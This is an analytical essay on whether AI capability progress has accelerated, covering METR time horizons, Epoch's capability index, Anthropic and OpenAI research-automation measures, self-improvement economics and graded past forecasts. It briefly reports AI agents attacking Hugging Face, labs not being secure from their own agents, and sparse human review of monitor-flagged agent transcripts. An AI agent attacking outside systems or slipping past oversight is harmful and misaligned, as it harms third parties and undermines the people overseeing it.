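METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. These rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. The periods overlap, so the figure for 2019 onwards includes the fast recent years, and growth before 2024 must have been slower than one doubling every 196.5 days.

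Some of the difference arises because METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 before making these estimates. These changes lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. That made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. METR thinks the new set is better but measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

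Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change in the ECI. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and about 15.5 points a year after that. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon doubled about every seven months before April 2024 and about every four months afterward, which is close to METR's figures.

This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the same measurement error may explain the 2024 acceleration in both measures. Benchmark designers choose tasks with current models in mind, and both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. If developers became better at training models for such tasks specifically, both measures would accelerate even if other abilities improved at the old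 pace.

The time scale may also be uneven. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. The horizon could grow in a burst simply because models had reached the 2-to-30-minute range.

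The best models crossed much of that stretch in 2024. By METR's earlier estimates, which Epoch lists, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February to 30 minutes for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, a doubling every 107 days. Growth slowed only slightly over the next 13 months, when the horizon doubled every 121 days to reach 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. If the easy stretch had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have slowed sharply. Each rate is calculated from only two models, but they suggest that real progress stayed fast after the doublings became harder.

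### Fitting a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a date at which a trend's slope changes. Epoch looked for one in the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible dates, fitting two straight lines that met at each date and stayed as close as possible to the scores. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be zero. Researchers therefore use scores that penalise a curve for each extra adjustable quantity. The bent line did better on two standard scores, the AIC and the BIC, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, the bent line scored better about 90 per cent of the time on the AIC and 80 per cent on the BIC.

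These penalties treat the date as one more adjustable number, although trying many dates makes it more likely that one will show a convincing bend by chance. Suppose a researcher tests one date chosen in advance and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the researcher instead tests 20 independent dates and reports the best, the risk is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Neighbouring dates are not independent, so the risk in a real search is lower than this calculation suggests, but still higher than 5 per cent.

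Ho and colleagues tested their method for false alarms on artificial data in which progress never accelerated. It detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise in the data and the period covered. When progress did double in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 40 per cent of its detections would be correct. In the real data on AI, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, slightly below the researchers' threshold of 2.

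A better test is whether a curve can predict data that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve this way on four measures of capability. Researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this after adding each new result. A single straight line was not the best predictor for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon or an index of mathematics. It was the best for the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the supposed change, too little to rule out a break.

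On the three measures where progress sped up, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Dividing models by how they work is safer than searching for the date when the trend changed, though researchers still chose this division after seeing the results. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not show whether growth changed once or is still speeding up.

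The date of the break is also less certain than "April 2024" implies. Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch's two lines had to meet at the breakpoint and so could not represent a sudden jump.

Later figures from Epoch AI allow for a jump by using separate trends for reasoning models and other models. The trend scores for 12 September 2024 are about 137.3 for the best reasoning model and about 132.6 for the best other model. The reasoning trend rises by about 14 points a year and the other by about 6, so extended backwards they meet in February 2024. A method that allows only bends can therefore make a jump in September look like a bend several months earlier.

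The jump between these trends was 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, so the arrival of reasoning models would not qualify, even though the trend that followed was more than twice as steep. A phase could begin this way, with a small jump and a large increase in pace.

### Three rates and one new model

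Doubling times that look very different can give predictions that are hard to tell apart over a few months. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and METR's January 2026 table gives it a horizon of 121 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 222 days later. With a doubling time of d days, the predicted horizon for that date is

121 × 2^(222/d).

| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
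|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 265 minutes |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 392 minutes |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 687 minutes |

METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. All three predictions fall inside that interval. If o3's horizon was exactly 121 minutes, the lower end implies a doubling time of about 15 months and the upper end implies 86 days. Supporters of the slow trend and of the fast trend could both have claimed that the result agreed with them.

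Starting from a single model adds error, because that model may be above or below the trend. METR's interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, so predictions starting from o3 range from 162 to 1,141 minutes. Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a horizon of 101 minutes. Starting from Opus 4 instead, the predictions for November are 195, 271 and 433 minutes at the slow, medium and fast rates. The measured 320 minutes then falls between the medium and fast rates, whereas starting from o3 puts it between the slow and medium rates. Fitting a line to many models averages out some of this error.

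The example is not a true forecast either, because METR included Claude Opus 4.5 when it calculated the three rates. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, notes that METR's first suggestion of faster growth in 2024 rested on only six data points. The post argues that the faster rate is real but will probably be temporary. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that spending cannot keep growing at the same pace once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

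### One benchmark against many

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more suddenly than either trend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best AI score rose from 0.5 per cent at release in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent by September.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
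|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

The ECI rose steadily over the same months. Epoch's trend, based on data from before GPT-6 Astra's release, predicted a leading score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, only about six weeks ahead of the trend.

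Both results can be right. In the equation behind the index, the score on a benchmark with a steep slope can go from nearly zero to nearly full marks while capability rises only moderately. Progress is also hard to see when scores are near zero, just as all-or-nothing marking hid it in the language models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

No one can say how many years of progress the jump on ARC-AGI-3 represents, because the benchmark had no earlier trend. If scores would otherwise have risen by half a point a year, the gain would be a discontinuity of 124 years, but there is no basis for assuming half a point rather than ten. The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that includes features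 OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

Scores on new benchmarks often rise fast. When researchers introduced GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39. Margondai and colleagues report that leading models passed the experts within about a year. They also cite a one-year gain of 67 points on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. However, they warn that some models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training, so a jump in score can come from memorised answers.

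A composite index can rise smoothly even when one important ability jumps. If one benchmark out of 41 rises suddenly, the other 40 dilute its effect, and a model that excels in a narrow field can have a modest overall score. For example, if a phase begins when AI can run a laboratory experiment unaided, the index might stay on its trend through that month. The ECI's steady trend is good evidence against a large jump in general benchmark performance in 2026, but forecasters who care about one ability need to track it separately.

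### The measurement ceiling

The predictions from the three METR rates move further apart over time. Starting from o3, they give horizons of about 7, 14 and 35 hours for April 2026. Globaia reports that METR's chart reached roughly 17 hours that month. This looks too high for the slowest rate, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR researcher, had put the older trend at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, which limits how much waiting longer helps to distinguish the rates.

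To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but it has few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January update raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, a few extra successes can greatly raise its estimated horizon.

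With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20 per cent and o3 stayed the same, the result in the earlier example would be 256 minutes, just below even the slowest prediction. In June METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. The horizon was therefore too uncertain to show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down in mid-2026.

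METR released new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

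Longer tasks let a benchmark measure more capable systems, but they don't show whether progress on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to the rest of people's work. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of it does not. He claims that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His comparison suggests that a phase defined by benchmark tasks could begin well before the same phase in people's work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because projects inside a company differ from those tasks in many ways.

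### A possible second break

METR also reported signs of a newer acceleration at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, it estimated that scores on the company's own version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more than this between methods.

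Some of the models behind this estimate are unreleased. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with the spring 2026 model Claude Mythos, and then continued at its earlier rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A one-time jump implies a very different future from a faster rate of progress, and outsiders lack some of the data needed to tell which occurred.

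Epoch's index shows no such break for the field as a whole. The best score from any company rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. The best score among Anthropic's released models on Epoch's list did rise faster, going from a rate of about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025 to about 22 a year over the following eight months. During that time Anthropic went from roughly three points behind OpenAI's best model to slightly ahead of it, so some of its acceleration could be catching up. The faster rate also depends on the end date. No later Anthropic model on the list had set a new company record by 1 September 2026, and extending the period to that date lowers the rate to about 17 points a year.

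## Evidence from laboratories that use AI to do AI research

Anthropic's models may have improved faster since October 2025 because AI took over part of the company's research. If so, AI research is a current example of the shift from assistance to automation. Testing this requires separate evidence of who does the work and how fast the models improve. A laboratory could hand all its programming to AI and progress no faster because its projects still had to wait for computers to run experiments, while another could double its pace with people directing every task because AI made those people more productive.

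### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic rates the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that an AL5 system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

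If a training run is too slow, a researcher at AL3 might tell Claude which records to read and which part of the program to change. At AL4, the researcher might ask Claude to find out why the run is slow and fix it, then check the result.

By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds without leading it. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

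These levels make the start of a phase easier to recognise than most stage schemes do, but someone still has to choose which level counts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their long-term assumptions if AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic had passed that threshold by August if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but was about halfway to it if only AL4 does.

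Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model that always overestimated AI's role would inflate both the February and August figures, but the rise between them could still be real. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index.

The rise may look steeper than the change in Claude's ability, because a task just short of AL4 counts the same as one that barely reaches AL3. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised it to AL4 within months. All-or-nothing scoring had a similar effect in the language-model experiments.

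The share of work that AI leads can also rise without people giving up any work. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27 per cent of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise. For example, if people direct 100 tasks and Claude then leads 35 new ones, Claude leads 26 per cent of all tasks (35/135), although people still direct as many as before.

Two figures are also too few to forecast when the transition will end. If we take February's share as 1 per cent, a straight line through both points reaches 90 per cent in late 2027, while an S-curve through them reaches it in early 2027.

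Supervision at AL4 need not be close, either. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that automatic monitors checked their actions and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people for review. The staff who set the tasks could also check the results, but nobody could have reviewed everything the agents did.

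### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meeting a target it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

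A target with a date is a useful test of whether timing can be forecast, and OpenAI met this one on time by its own measurements. But the definition has no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so another observer could look at the same system and conclude that OpenAI missed the target.

From January to July, OpenAI's agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This places the longer tasks in the period of partnership, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

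Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Running time doesn't measure output, however, because eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI warns that its computing power had grown as well.

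Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more, because Anthropic reports the share of work at each level of autonomy, while OpenAI reports running time, success rates and interventions. A common measure seems feasible, because OpenAI already sorts its agents' work by another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

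### Engineering and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also finds that people still have an advantage in choosing goals. Claude was much worse at this, although it could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic compares this with a career, in which new employees fix a fault that someone else has described, more experienced ones receive a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. This resembles a phase model, but machines have often gained abilities in a different order from people, so the comparison is weak evidence about what AI will learn next.

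Measuring automation by who does the work can hide this weakness. Suppose an agent receives a research question, writes all the code and runs every experiment, but specialists reject its conclusions because the experiments did not answer the question. The work might still count as AL4 because the agent completed most of the task under supervision. Assessing whether AI can replace researchers also requires assessing the quality of its work.

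### When more code does not mean more software

Automating one part of a job can leave people with more work in another. Suppose programmers write twice as much code with AI, but people still have to review and test all of it, so the team releases only 25 per cent more software. Each release then involves 1.6 times as much code as before (2/1.25).

The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Faster coding then lengthens the review queue until the company adds reviewers, automates review or accepts less review.

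AI can remove bottlenecks too. Some OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had failed for technical reasons. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit future progress. It also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

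The amount of code a laboratory produces is therefore a poor measure of its progress, as are the number of agents it runs and the amount its staff spend on them. These measures show that the work has changed, but finding out whether the models are improving faster requires measuring the models themselves.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this acceleration. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were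 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, including the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the index result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR adds that its measure might exaggerate progress because the tasks are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

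METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's share is harder to check than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone at Anthropic without AI.

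Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing independently. In the usual sequence, self-improvement comes last, after machines can work alone. At Anthropic, AI seems to have started speeding up its own improvement while people were still directing the work, so the last two phases may not begin in that order.

### What staff believe about their own speed

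Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own trial with software developers had shown that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

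Even an accurate measure of individual productivity would not show how fast the models improve, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if people worked about five times as fast, and cites a model in which they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing at the time, which the post takes to mean working about 40 times as fast.

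If the reported 12-fold gain were accurate, progress should have more than doubled according to either of the lower figures, but not according to Anthropic's. METR's estimate that progress roughly doubled is consistent with two explanations. Staff may be exaggerating a smaller gain, or large gains in labour may have a limited effect on progress.

### A threshold near two

In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

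In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. thezvi notes that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 in November by adding newer, unreleased models.

A phase defined by a numerical threshold may therefore have no recognisable start. If the plausible values run from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell whether a company has crossed a threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

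Close observers had little warning of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Some of the data that could have warned them were private.

Much of the evidence is still private. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

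The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might gain from appearing to progress quickly, but it might also prefer to appear below a safety threshold. Outside readers can't correct for either motive without the missing data.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a simpler way to compare companies, by publishing how well their models predict text that was not in the training data. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had since fallen below 0.8. If companies used the same test set, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up, whoever did the research. According to the post, however, it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at each level of loss.

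### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up a company's progress without making that progress keep accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computers. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because research also gets harder as it advances.

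Their calculation follows an improvement round the feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

a × b × c > 1.

Here a is the return to research (r in the simpler feedback equation), or how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, b is how much research effort rises with capability, and c is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can reach the same capability with a third of the training compute.

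Researchers do not know these factors well. Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency include threefold a year for the first stage of training and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort tripled each year, *a* would be 1 under the first estimate and about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) under the second.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index to get a single threshold. They found that each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. We can read this as the increase needed to keep pace with the rising difficulty of research. With fixed staff and computers, a laboratory would slow down below that threshold and speed up above it.

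Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helped them to estimate that, since the launch of coding agents, each point had raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate, ten points would raise productivity about 2.4-fold (1.09^10), but maintaining the pace of progress would require about a fourfold rise (1.15^10). They concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but that the effect had been growing and could make it so in the near future.

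This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. On these figures, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself (ln 1.09 / ln 1.15). If more staff or computers give progress an initial boost, the loop adds a further 60 per cent of that boost, then 36 per cent, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 times the original boost (1/(1 − 0.6)). A loop with half the required strength would eventually double the growth that outside inputs produce, but progress would still slow if those inputs stopped growing.

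The two findings are not fully independent, because Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, works at METR. The 9 per cent figure also comes from the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. If engineers overestimate AI's help, the true figure is lower. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the computing power that AI agents use for research, and they ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents.

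A loop that crosses the threshold may soon fall below it again. Suppose training a model requires two processes that initially cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement raises it by only 9 per cent more, because almost all the remaining cost is in the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". The spurt could easily look like the start of the final phase during the first improvement.

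The acceleration could also be limited to narrow abilities. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not much better at most other work. AI research would then have entered the self-improving phase while other occupations were still in the partnership phase.

The calculation also leaves out decisions to stop. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity dangers. In the following week, it cut the computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

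## How past forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast when machines will match people and when they will begin to improve themselves. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened, judging the order, timing and size of changes separately.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 2012

In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced well-known AI predictions to their original sources. He placed the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would design better machines and set off an "explosive development in science" in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect in about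 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

Some of these forecasters predicted the order of developments better than their timing. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any man's work within twenty years, but he added that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face services. In 2026, robots still struggle with household tasks, while AI writes most of the code at some companies.

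Early researchers also misjudged the order in which AI abilities would arrive. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. On that view, a champion chess program would have been a sign that general intelligence was close. But when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it could do almost nothing except play chess, so anyone relying on that sign would have been misled.

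In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is the most notorious prediction of the period, but it may not be genuine, because Minsky denied saying it and the article contained many other errors. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what researchers believed. In it, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so most of the respondents had been wrong, though the largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, had not yet been.

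Armstrong and Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 predictions found, as Sarma and colleagues report, that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is a reason to distrust dates from experts, but the sample was narrow. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for an institute co-founded by one of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, assembled the original collection. They might have found quite different forecasts among machine-learning researchers.

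Published forecasts also leave out most of the sceptics. The great majority of early AI papers gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Many confident dates were wrong, but the published record is too incomplete to establish how wrong the field as a whole was.

Some critics foresaw what AI was missing but did not say when it would arrive. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a job anyone could easily describe. This is a fair description of a modern neural network. Two years later he wrote, correctly, that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough.

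### Scoring a scenario by its pace

Since 2021 some forecasters have written scenarios detailed enough for readers to check line by line. That year the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published one covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate and lists a few misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped Kokotajlo write his next scenario, so he is not an independent judge.

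That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It has unreliable AI agents appearing in 2025, AI automating much of the coding at a fictional company in early 2026, and China concentrating its AI effort in mid-2026. AI then goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is a phase model with dates, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has graded it as the dates passed.

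AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

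| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The project estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario had full coding automation arriving around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by 0.65 gives 32 months, which would move the date to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

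The 65 per cent depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The choice of forecast also matters. The 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error and was the only one readers saw in 2025.

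In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the improvement may be due to its dropping some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 coding test, where progress had been especially slow. It conceded that its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", looked wrong, because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects. It also did not give a passing grade on security, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was safe from its own AI agents.

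Expressing progress as a percentage of the predicted pace is useful only while events follow roughly the predicted path. China's predicted consolidation may come late or never, and a percentage can't show which. So far, events have followed the predicted order fairly well in coding, where unreliable agents came before widespread automation, and less well in politics. Coding was also easier to predict, because companies were already selling coding assistants in April 2025.

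### Changing dates for an automated coder

The project's main milestone is now the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Companies can have both, so nobody will observe one making this choice. People could therefore argue for months about whether an AI had reached the milestone, even though the definition is clear in principle.

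Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI 2027 team had postponed its forecast by years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that some of these reports compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the total probability reaches 50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030, so comparing them would suggest a three-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

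The dates did move, however. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median at the time they began writing. Lifland's median was later. AI Futures Project gives it as 2030 for a slightly stronger milestone, at a time when the project's model gave December 2028.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
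| Automated coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
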